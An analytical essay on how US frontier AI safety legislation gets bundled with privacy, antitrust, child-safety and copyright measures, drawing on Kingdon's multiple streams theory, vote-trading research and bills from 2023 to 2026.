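# Bundling AI safety policy with privacy, antitrust and platform regulation

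## What is being bundled, and in what ways

Bundling means combining AI safety measures with other policy questions in one bill, deal, campaign or regulator's remit. Governments have begun to write laws to prevent very capable AI systems from causing disasters, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping their developer's control. These laws cover many of the same companies that campaigners on personal data, monopoly power, online platforms and copyright have long fought, and legislators often address these issues together. People disagree about whether bundling helps. A broad package can attract votes that a narrow safety bill would not get, but it can also fail because of its most disputed part.

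A framework from September 2023, now mostly of historical interest, shows how much one package can include. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed it while leading the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law (*Senator Blumenthal Week In Review*, 2023). Under its licensing proposal, companies developing models like GPT-4 would have had to register with an independent oversight body, test their models before release and report adverse incidents (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). The framework also called for a right to sue for people whose privacy or civil rights an AI system violates, export controls against China and Russia, watermarks on deepfakes and strict limits on generative AI involving children. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that AI is not covered by Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields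 online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Critics of the platforms had wanted to narrow that provision since long before ChatGPT.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress never enacted the framework. In September 2025 he and Hawley introduced a much smaller bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers of the largest models would have to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme and could not deploy them otherwise. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill drops the framework's provisions on Section 230 and children's use, and reduces licensing to a topic for a later report to Congress. It keeps some of the framework's breadth in its definition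 of an "adverse AI incident", which covers loss of control and weaponization but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### What a frontier safety measure requires

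Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use a stand-in, usually the amount of computation used in training. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage, which bills also define with numbers. The state bills compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier safety measure is a legal duty aimed at that risk.

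In an analysis that runs through June 2026, CSIS found four duties in all nine frameworks it examined, six of them US state bills. A developer must write a safety framework, a document that describes the severe harms its models might enable and how the company will respond. It must also assess its models for dangerous capabilities, put mitigations in place, and publish the framework, with redactions for trade secrets. Most of the nine also call for protection of model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model), whistleblower protections, and incident reports, which New York's RAISE Act makes due within 72 hours. The frameworks differ on outside evaluation, which Illinois legislators made mandatory, while those in California and New York removed the requirement from their bills before the governors signed them.

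Frontier AI laws attach duties to a model before anyone has settled on a use for it, while many other AI bills regulate particular uses, such as hiring, credit or election advertising. In 2025 state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain in *Mapping AI Policy* that the press calls all of them "AI legislation". Colorado's 2024 act, in the form the legislature passed, requires developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A system counts as high-risk because of the decisions it influences, whatever its size, so a ten-person firm selling software that ranks job applicants could fall under such a law without being covered by a frontier law. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the further upstream a rule applies, the less it can distinguish harmful uses from good ones.

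### The older agendas

Privacy campaigners want to limit what companies collect about people and let individuals enforce those limits. Their standard AI example is Clearview AI, which scraped billions of images from sites such as Facebook to build a facial recognition service. It settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy act and other state laws for $50 million. Curl and Rozenshtein think privacy may be more tractable than other AI risks, because states have spent years building law that they can adapt. But a comprehensive federal statute keeps stalling. In *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), the industry-friendly think tank ITIF urged Congress to pass one that overrides state laws. Advocates who won strong state rules see that override as a loss, and the two camps also disagree over whether individuals may sue.

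Antitrust campaigners want to stop a few firms from using their hold on one market to capture the next. In AI they point to companies that control chips, cloud computing, data or distribution. Their best-known bill in Congress, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would bar the largest platforms from favouring their own products over rivals'. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version in 2022, but Senate leaders did not bring it to the floor. Lobbying by the platforms and scarce floor time are part of the reason, but people also disagree about whether new rules are needed. ITIF examined the fears that firms with key inputs will control the AI market and that AI will reinforce existing monopolies, and concluded that neither warrants new policy.

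Campaigners for platform regulation, above all for children's safety, want companies to answer for how they design their services. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as compulsive use and sexual exploitation. Campaigners now blame chatbots as well as social media for harming children. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that many of the narrow bills had support from both parties, while KOSA and other broad ones divided them over enforcement and what would happen to state laws. Free-speech law is another obstacle. Federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes, reasoning that they could chill parody and satire.

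Copyright campaigners want AI companies to ask permission and pay before training on creative work, and they want performers to control digital copies of their voices and faces. Tennessee has extended artists' publicity rights to AI-generated voices, and the NO FAKES Act would create a federal right against unauthorised replicas. Developers answer that training on published work is fair use, and many legislators have been content to let the courts decide. Bills on replicas face the same objection about parody as the deepfake laws. Unlike most of the other agendas, the complaint about training concerns how companies make a model, so it affects frontier developers at the same stage as a safety law does.

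### Five ways of joining them

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "coupling" for attaching a proposal to a problem and a favourable political moment. Legislators and campaigners join frontier AI safety to privacy, antitrust and platform regulation in five ways.

The simplest way to bundle these issues is to put them in one bill, so that a single vote decides them all. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft that combined the text of KOSA and the NO FAKES Act with an override of state AI laws, as IAPP reported in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, includes duties for frontier developers as well as provisions on fraud, cybersecurity and data-centre energy use, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

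In a logroll, or trade between bills, each side backs the other's provision to get its own, and the provisions need not start out in the same text. In June 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the White House was offering to support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in exchange for an override of some state AI laws. Frontier safety can be traded away in such a deal, since a broad enough override would also displace state frontier laws.

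Sponsors can also attach a measure to a must-pass bill, usually the annual defence act. Congress used the 2026 act to set rules for how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, and by June the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee were trying to add their own online-safety measures to the next one, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

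A shared campaign unites supporters of different policies without combining the policies in one bill. When Senator Chris Van Hollen ran for Democratic leader in November 2026, his AI plan called for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and praised the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). People who support the plan are supporting both measures, even if Congress drafts them separately.

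Assigning several subjects to one regulator keeps them bundled after a law is enacted. Blumenthal and Hawley's proposed oversight body would have licensed general-purpose models and facial recognition, enforced liability for privacy and civil rights violations, and monitored AI's effect on employment. In such a body, the staff's priorities and budget determine how much effort goes to catastrophic risk more than any vote does.

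### Preemption, committees and the 60-vote threshold

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law on the same subject, and it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes two forms. Congress can write the override into a statute, or courts can infer it, either because federal regulation leaves no room for state rules or because the two conflict. Courts can infer preemption even when a statute has an express clause. In a 2000 case against Honda, the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety law overrode injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not cover. Negotiators who agree on careful wording may therefore override more state law than they intended.

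For frontier safety, how far federal law overrides state law matters more than whether it does. Under floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum and states may go beyond it. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal ones. Ceiling preemption forbids states to go further. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier laws, so a federal ceiling below theirs would reduce what developers must do, while a federal floor as strict as theirs would extend similar duties to the rest of the country. Supporters of broad preemption cite the cost of complying with many different laws, while opponents say states need room to experiment.

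A bill normally goes to a committee before it reaches a vote, and the committee's chair has great influence over whether it moves. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote in its 2024 roadmap that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". The Senate Commerce Committee oversees interstate commerce, technology policy and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), while antitrust and copyright belong to the Judiciary Committee. Hawley and Blumenthal did their early AI work on a Judiciary subcommittee, but their 2025 bill went to Commerce. A package that spans these jurisdictions may need the support of several chairs, each with their own bills to protect.

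In the Senate, a minority can also block most bills by refusing to let debate end, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes the votes of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Most bills can face this vote twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for spending and revenue, needs only a simple majority, according to Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster, and what would it take to eliminate it?*. A law that regulates AI developers fits poorly into that exception. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 with at most 56 Senate seats, by the count in a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), so an AI bill would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat backed it. Its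 sponsor may therefore gain more from adding a children's safety provision that wins four more votes than from a stricter testing rule that wins none.

### What bundling can change

Bundling can affect whether a frontier safety measure passes, how strong it is, when it arrives and how much attention catastrophic risk gets, and it can help with some of these while hurting others. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If the override helped the draft pass with the blocking power intact, federal law would go well beyond what the states now require. If bargaining removed that power and kept the override, the public would have less protection than before, even though Congress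 had passed an AI safety law.

Attention is harder to measure, partly because a wide agenda can raise the total while shrinking one subject's share. Hickenlooper's letter warns of a catastrophic incident, but only after raising entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water. Its proposals include third-party evaluation of models, a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves, and the promotion of competition. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, sort the inquiries that lawmakers plan for 2027 under ten headings, from chips and data centres to platforms, privacy and elections. Grouping catastrophic risk with these other subjects may bring it to the notice of legislators who would otherwise ignore it, or may use up the hearings and staff time that it needs.

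It is useful to compare each bundled measure with what it would probably have achieved alone, though nobody observes that directly. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposals come close to allowing this comparison. Their broad 2023 framework never became law, but their narrow 2025 bill had not reached a vote a year later either, so breadth alone cannot explain the framework's failure.

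## How separate issues become joined: the multiple streams framework

Hawley and Blumenthal's narrow bill stalled just as their broad framework had, so something besides breadth must affect whether Congress acts. Kingdon attributed much of this to timing. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, he conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government, mostly about health and transport, and asked which subjects took up their time and why. He concluded that advocates often already have a remedy and wait until they can present it as the answer to whatever is worrying officials. Officials seldom start with a problem and then look for the best remedy. His multiple streams framework describes how subjects with separate histories come to share a bill.

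### Solutions that wait for a problem

Kingdon borrowed the idea from research on universities. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described "organized anarchies", organisations whose members have inconsistent preferences, understand their own procedures poorly, and drift in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive there more or less separately. They compared each occasion to a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. They used the computer as an example of a solution, since people who have one look for problems it could solve.

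They also built a simulation in which attaching more problems to a choice, as bundling does, raised the effort needed to settle it. Ten decision makers faced ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. In the hardest setting, each problem required all the useful effort the group could supply in one period, so a choice with three problems took everyone three periods. In most settings, the organisation rarely made decisions by working through the problems. It usually decided before any problem had reached the choice, or after the problems had moved to another one.

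The early decisions in the simulation resemble bills that pass quickly before anyone adds to them, and the late ones resemble bills that pass once their sponsors drop the hard part. In the simulation, however, adding a problem to a choice brings in no new participants, so it only makes the decision harder. In Congress, an addition can also bring in supporters, and Kingdon's version allows for this.

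### Three streams and a window

Kingdon sorted the activity around government into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something that government should address. They learn about conditions from indicators such as an unemployment rate, from focusing events such as accidents, and from feedback on existing programmes. This information does not settle how to define the problem. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) point out in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, their restatement of the theory, that people could treat COVID-19 as a matter of public health, civil rights, the economy or globalisation, and that more data would not show which was right. AI is at least as ambiguous. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, one campaigner will see a defective product, another will see a badly regulated platform, and a third will see evidence that developers cannot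 control what they build.

The policy stream consists of specialists and their proposals. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces passages in which Kingdon describes researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest-group analysts trying out ideas over lunch, in papers and in draft bills. He compares this to the "primeval soup" from which life emerged, because ideas collide and recombine. Specialists float a proposal, revise it in response to the reaction and float it again. Kingdon calls this softening up, and it often takes years. The proposals most likely to survive are workable and affordable, fit the specialists' values and could plausibly win a majority.

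The political stream covers elections, the party balance, pressure from interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. The three streams usually run separately. A policy window opens when a problem suddenly looks urgent or when the politics shift. Elections, annual defence bills and laws that need renewal open windows on a schedule. Even a good, finished proposal cannot open a window by itself, so its backers need to be ready when one opens. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest their time, money and reputation in promoting a proposal.

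Kingdon was explaining how subjects reach the agenda, which is only one step toward a law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, separately asks why governments never adopt some policies that reach the agenda. To explain adoption, Herweg and colleagues add a "decision window", in which a political leader builds a majority through concessions, package deals and manipulation. Bundling can therefore happen when advocates join a proposal to a problem to get attention for it, and again when leaders join it to other proposals to get votes.

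### Coupling and spillover

Coupling brings all three streams together while a window is open, and Kingdon illustrates it with urban mass transit. Supporters of federal money for buses and rail first presented the programme as a cure for traffic congestion, then as an environmental measure when pollution became the pressing issue, and then as a way to save energy after the oil shortages of the 1970s. If any of the three streams is missing, the subject usually drops off the agenda again. A frightening problem with no workable proposal gets hearings and then fades, as does a good proposal that no majority wants.

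Success on one subject can also make a window more likely on a similar one, which Kingdon called spillover. His main example was deregulation. Economists had argued for years that federal control of airline routes and fares kept prices high. Inflation in the 1970s gave politicians a reason to listen, and Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. Trucking deregulation faced stronger opposition because established haulage firms and the Teamsters union both benefited from regulated rates. But politicians had now seen that deregulation could win them credit, and its advocates could cite the airlines as a precedent. Much of the airline coalition was also available to campaign on trucking. In 1980 Congress loosened controls on both trucking and railways.

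Congress made these changes in separate laws, which is an alternative to bundling. Supporters of a frontier safety measure could let a child-safety law pass first and then cite it as a precedent. This would work only if legislators saw the two subjects as similar, as they did with airlines and trucks. They might not, because protecting a chatbot's users from the chatbot is fairly different from protecting the public from a stolen or uncontrolled model.

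### What the theory implies for bundling

Softening up a proposal takes years, while a window may stay open for months, so whoever already has a text when a new problem appears has a large advantage, even if they wrote it for something else. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, collects American cases. The Treasury had sketched a bank rescue months before it needed one in 2008. Surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. After the SolarWinds hack came to light in 2020, Congress drew on recommendations that a cybersecurity commission had published nine months earlier, though the resulting law on incident reporting did not pass until 2022. Because these proposals all succeeded, the cases don't show how many prepared proposals failed. In all three, as gabsherm points out, the winning text came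 through relationships inside government, which most AI safety groups cannot count on.

Attaching an old proposal to a new problem in this way may do little to solve it. Excluding AI from Section 230, as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023, would let more people sue over what an AI system produces. The threat of lawsuits might make developers more careful, but it would not require anyone to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. How people describe a problem affects which remedies they find suitable. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019), one of the first papers to apply Kingdon's ideas to catastrophic AI risk, gives the example of transport for disabled people. People who see a transport problem may be satisfied with special vans, while those who see a civil rights problem will want every bus and subway station rebuilt.

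Some links between the older agendas and catastrophic risk are more substantive. Perry and Uuk note that stronger privacy law is an indirect measure against AI risk, because it would reduce the data available for training and so slow AI development. It is unclear how large the effect would be, since developers can also license or generate data.

A frontier safety measure can also borrow support from another issue. It has few natural constituents of its own, because the people it would protect do not know who they are. Joining it to a child-safety bill gains it the support of parents' groups that already know how to lobby, but also the bill's opponents. The choice of partner can also change who joins the fight. Perry and Uuk expect the fight over AI safety standards to stay mostly among regulators, experts and business, and the fight over a basic income for displaced workers to split the country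 by who pays and who gains. A bill that combined the two would probably split the country in the same way.

### What federal agencies had written before ChatGPT

If proposals have to exist before the policy window opens, it matters which ones the US government already had. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key AI strategy papers. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and indicators they mentioned. He then sorted most of these labels into three groups: "traditional" (economic growth, international competition and technical progress), "transformative" (ethics and social goals) and hybrid (subjects such as privacy and safety). To keep the longest reports from dominating, he calculated each topic's share within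 each document before comparing them.

In the documents, 84% of the indicators and nearly 96% of the focusing events were traditional. Schiff found few mentions of the widely reported scandals over biased facial recognition and wrongful arrests, or of Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI. He also counted how often the documents presented AI in terms of innovation, ethics or geopolitics.

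| Frame | Documents that use it | Documents in which it is the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Ethics appeared almost everywhere but seldom dominated. It was prominent in introductions and mission statements but much less so in the detailed recommendations. Cooperation (mainly between government and industry), research funding, access to data, and a larger technical workforce made up 53% of the solutions. Schiff's scheme had no category for catastrophic risk. The nearest were safety, misuse by hostile actors, and value alignment, which he grouped with fairness, inequality, human rights and vulnerable people. That group accounted for about 16% of the problems mentioned.

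Schiff offers three explanations, the first two from Kingdon's theory. Officials favour problems that seem to have a technical fix, so privacy fares better than inequality. Some remedies, such as redistribution or strict precautionary rules, go beyond what American policymakers will accept. And agencies translate broad goals into their own routines, so the road safety agency will readily work on the safety of driverless cars but not on social inequality.

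Schiff's finding about ethics is a caution for anyone planning a bundle. Officials often treated public trust as a way to get people to adopt AI, and unfairness as something that might slow adoption. Ethics got onto the agenda by being tied to innovation, and that tie then shaped what ethics meant. Schiff does not see this as entirely a loss, because abstract goals may take effect by becoming ordinary engineering practice.

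One person did all the coding for the study, so there was no check on whether another reader would have applied the labels the same way. The documents come mostly from executive agencies and leave out hearings and lobbying. Counting paragraphs measures what officials wrote about, which may differ from what they would fund or enforce. Even so, the findings make it unlikely that the agencies had a frontier safety law ready to send to Congress.

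### The window of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months concerns about AI had filled the problem stream. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Members of both parties were interested, but there was no worked-out text that defined which models a law would cover, who would test them and what would count as failing.

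Senators filled part of the gap with ideas they already had. Blumenthal opened that hearing by saying Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. That comparison leads naturally to the remedies that critics of social media already wanted, and his framework with Hawley that September combined several of them, such as the change to Section 230, with the licensing of frontier models.

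President Biden moved faster than Congress. His executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations. This counts somewhat against the theory, since officials devised a new frontier rule while the window was open. But they needed no votes in Congress and took their authority from an old statute. The order also covered workers, civil rights, privacy and competition, so it was itself a bundle. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

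In December 2024, Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window had been too small for what safety advocates tried to achieve. He thought their alliances had hurt them. In Europe, their effort to save the AI Act tied them to a broad coalition whose other demands industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, endorsements from groups such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA let opponents portray a frontier safety bill as a general attempt to slow AI down. Leicht would have preferred advocates to focus on building expert bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes and leave binding rules until the dangers were more visible.

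Events since then have gone partly against him. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws. The early defeats may have done some of the softening up that Kingdon described, although the models' growing capabilities may explain the laws just as well. The American institute also did not provide lasting influence, since the government restructured it and narrowed its mission, as gabsherm notes. Leicht had warned that its ties to more contentious policy left it exposed.

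### The window of 2026

Three years later the policy stream was much fuller. CSIS found that frontier bills had converged on the same core duties, as one would expect after years of proposals and amendments. The Senate also had Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. The problem had become more concrete too. Bracy (2026) reported in *AI risks are here* that governments had turned their attention to AI and cybersecurity after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved able to find thousands of vulnerabilities in critical systems, and that Trump had signed an executive order on the subject. By September, Solender was describing an "AI panic" on Capitol Hill. In November, Democrats won the midterm elections.

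Bracy was covering a conference panel on which shocks might lead to new regulation. The panel considered cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure and harm to children. Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist at ZoomInfo, observed that the biggest event does not always bring new rules, and that timing, public pressure and the way shocks combine also matter. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". That helps explain why KOSA kept coming up in the year's AI negotiations, along with the NO FAKES Act. The duty of care in September's Senate draft has the same legal form as KOSA's. Van Hollen's plan brought in antitrust after the election.

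The justification for overriding state laws also changed, as it had for mass transit. Supporters had mostly defended the override as relief from compliance costs. Once the September draft paired it with a power to block unsafe models, a senator could present it as part of a national safety system.

In 2023 senators used older proposals in place of frontier rules that had not yet been written. By 2026 the frontier rules had been drafted, and negotiators added the older proposals mainly to attract votes or settle a trade. In Herweg and colleagues' terms, much of the joining had moved from the agenda stage to the decision window. This made it more likely that frontier safety would get specific provisions, but also more likely that negotiators would bargain them away. Because unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, the election also gave Republicans who wanted an override a reason to settle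 before January and Democrats a reason to wait.

### How well the theory holds up

Critics have long objected that the streams are not independent, and AI policy offers many examples. Frontier developers publish evidence of danger, write the safety frameworks that legislators copy, and lobby over the resulting bills, so the same companies are active in all three streams. Hawley and Blumenthal both draft proposals and decide on them. Even Cohen and colleagues wrote in 1972 that their streams were "not completely independent". Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a "conceptual device", and that the streams need only flow as if they were independent. This reply protects the framework, but it also means that evidence of dependence cannot refute the assumption, so the theory has to be tested on its other claims.

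Those claims have often gone untested. Paul Cairney and Michael Jones concluded in 2016 that much of the research citing Kingdon uses his theory only superficially. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis set out to answer such critics in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, but their own survey supports the complaint. Of the 3,459 journal articles they found from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, only 334 said in their abstracts that they used it. That count probably misses some real applications, but not enough to explain the gap. The three also acknowledge that scholars who share Kingdon's vocabulary do not always share his definitions. This makes the theory harder to test, because a loose enough definition of "window" will fit any law after it has passed.

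The handbook chapter *The garbage can model* raises a different objection, that the theory focuses on things that change quickly, such as moods and majorities, and neglects forces that barely change over decades. That seems right for Congress. The 60-vote threshold, the divided committee jurisdictions and the dispute over state law were all present in both 2023 and 2026. Kingdon's framework can account for the surge of interest in both years, but those lasting obstacles better explain why neither surge quickly produced a federal frontier law.

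The framework's defenders have answered the charge of vagueness by writing testable hypotheses. Herweg and colleagues expect, for example, that a government will very likely act once it thinks a problem threatens its re-election. They also make predictions about autocracies, such as that officials and others will more readily draw attention to a problem that past government policy did not cause, because bureaucrats fear punishment for reporting failures. None of these hypotheses concerns bundling, but the theory implies some that do. Provisions fully drafted before a window opens should survive into the final bill more often than provisions that negotiators write while it is open. Frontier rules should also be more specific in packages from 2026 than in those from 2023, and so far they are, although one comparison is weak evidence. It would count against the theory if Congress in 2027 had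 ready texts, a visible danger and a willing majority, and still passed mainly measures that nobody had drafted beforehand.

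## How a package gains or loses votes

When negotiators assemble a bill in what Herweg and colleagues call the decision window, each provision they add can win some votes and lose others. Already drafted text and a frightening problem may get a frontier safety measure into the negotiations, but the bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Legislators can trade votes explicitly, across separate bills, or implicitly, within a single bill. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reviews theory and laboratory experiments on both kinds of trade. Explicit trades depend on trust when the votes come one after another. In experiments the review describes, participants approved early proposals more often than later ones, so a group whose bill comes second risks giving its votes and getting nothing back.

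A sweetener is a provision, such as money for a project in a legislator's state, that leaders add to win over legislators who care little about the bill's main purpose. A rider is a provision, often unrelated, that someone attaches to a bill that is likely to pass. Its sponsors don't need a majority for the rider, as long as they don't break up the majority for the larger bill. A killer amendment breaks up that majority, and its backers may intend it to. The same text can be a sweetener in one bill and a killer in another, because its effect depends on who already supports the bill.

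### A Senate of three blocs

Suppose each senator scores every provision and votes for a bill if the scores total more than zero. The 40 senators in bloc A score frontier safety rules at +3 and platform rules at −1. The 35 in bloc B score frontier safety rules at −1 and platform rules at +3. The 25 in bloc C score both at −1. These blocs are invented, and real ones would be less tidy.

| Bill | A (40) | B (35) | C (25) | Votes |
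|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules alone | +3 | −1 | −1 | 40 |
| Platform rules alone | −1 | +3 | −1 | 35 |
| Safety and platform rules | +2 | +2 | −2 | 75 |
| Safety, platform and preemption | −2 | +1 | +1 | 60 |
| Platform and preemption | −5 | +2 | +2 | 60 |
| Safety, platform and a clause B dislikes | +2 | −1 | −2 | 40 |

Neither measure can pass alone. Together they get 75 votes, although 60 senators oppose the safety rules and 65 oppose the platform rules.

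Preemption is worth −4 to A, −1 to B and +3 to C. Adding it loses the 40 votes of A, the safety bloc, even though the bill still contains A's own provision. It also gains C's 25 votes, so the package passes with exactly 60.

Preemption would lose a separate vote 75 to 25, and A and B would both be better off without it, so it survives only if the leaders who write the bill can prevent that vote. The safety rules are in an even weaker position. B and C would each gain a point by deleting them, and a bill with only platform rules and preemption would still get 60 votes. Once the safety bloc has left the coalition, none of the senators whose votes the bill needs wants the safety rules, so something else has to keep them in, such as a president's insistence or the fear of public anger. The safety rules could be dropped in the same way from any real bargain that offers preemption in return for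 them.

If negotiators replace preemption with a clause worth −3 to B and nothing to the other two blocs, B's score drops to −1 and the package fails with 40 votes. Safety advocates who consulted only their own bloc would not expect the failure, because the clause leaves A's score unchanged.

A provision changes the vote count only if it moves a bloc's net gain from the package across zero. Doubling the strength of the safety rules might please A, but it would add no votes because A's 40 senators were already voting yes.

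### Whether trades help the group

Combining the safety and platform rules helps A and B and hurts C. One way to judge the result is to add up all 100 senators' scores. The two-part package totals +100, which is better than passing neither measure. Adding preemption lowers the total to −20, but the package still passes.

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended vote trading because it lets people with strong preferences prevail over people who hardly care. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, replied that trades benefit the traders but may harm everyone else. In their example, which Casella and Macé work through, three voters decide on six proposals by majority vote. Without trading, all six pass and each voter ends up with a score of +2. Voter 2 strongly dislikes a proposal that voter 3 mildly supports, and the reverse is true of another, so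 they swap votes and defeat both. Each gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4. The other two pairs then make the same kind of trade.

| After | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every trade benefits both people who make it, but after three trades all six proposals have failed and everyone is worse off than at the start. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably good for society and that the harm came when everybody traded. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in a reply that shares the main title *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, extended the result to votes that require unanimity. Casella and Macé report a later proof that, if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always reaches a stable outcome that nobody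 can improve on without hurting someone else, though real legislators may not find that sequence.

Bundling also gives power to whoever writes the bills. Casella and Macé describe an example by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which three voters face three measures, each worth +3 to one voter and −2 to the other two. Each measure fails alone, and a single bill containing all three also fails because it is worth −1 to everyone. But a leader can cut each measure in half and write three bills, each joining halves of two different measures. Each bill then passes because it is worth +0.5 to two voters and −2 to the third. All three measures become law, and each voter ends up at −1. Legislators who judge each bill on its own can therefore approve a set of bills that they would all have rejected as a whole.

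In a model by Jones (2024), *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, only about 38.5% of vote trades improved a committee's expected total welfare. The committee has 11 members who vote on two issues. They know the general spread of opinion but not a trading partner's views, and each judges a trade as if nobody else will make one. Jones based the members' preferences on answers to the American National Election Survey about economic inequality and government regulation.

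The share of trades that helped depended heavily on how strongly people felt. When Jones assumed that one side of each issue cared intensely and the other hardly at all, about 95% of trades helped, though the gains shrank once everyone could trade. When most people on both sides felt strongly, none did. A and B in the Senate example resemble the first case, because each wants its own measure much more than the other bloc minds it. Real safety rules would also resemble it if most opponents were only sceptical, but not if they saw the rules as a serious threat to American industry.

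Jones's committee members swap individual votes rather than vote on bundled bills, and the survey covers ordinary citizens. Jones's totals and those in the Senate example also count only the people who vote. A catastrophe would mostly harm people with no vote on the bill, so a trade that leaves senators as a group slightly worse off could still benefit the public.

Vote trading is hard to study because legislators seldom admit to it, but the British Parliament of the 1840s offers an unusually clear case. Its rules barred MPs from deciding on railway projects in which they had an interest, so committees of five disinterested members judged the projects instead. An MP could still help a colleague's railway on one committee while the colleague helped his on another. *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, by Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, compared MPs who had such opportunities with those who did not,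 and estimated that trading accounted for nearly a quarter of the railway bills approved. Companies that could have benefited from a trade were later worth less than other railways, and investors lost between a third of a percent and 1% of GDP. This is evidence that trading favours for private or local gain does harm, but it is weaker evidence about trades between two policies that each benefit the whole country.

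Evidence from Congress is less direct. Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini found in *Logrolling in Congress* that members who formed ties in their school years tended to vote together, depending on how much a bill mattered to their own agendas. Trading votes didn't seem to make members more effective at legislating, but it strongly predicted promotion to leadership. Omar Guerrero's study of more than 9 million congressional votes over 40 years found more trading in the Senate than in the House and an overall decline in recent Congresses, according to INET Oxford's summary. If that decline is real, frontier safety advocates may find it harder to make informal deals than their predecessors did, and may depend more on putting both sides' provisions in one bill.

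### How well large bills carry small ones

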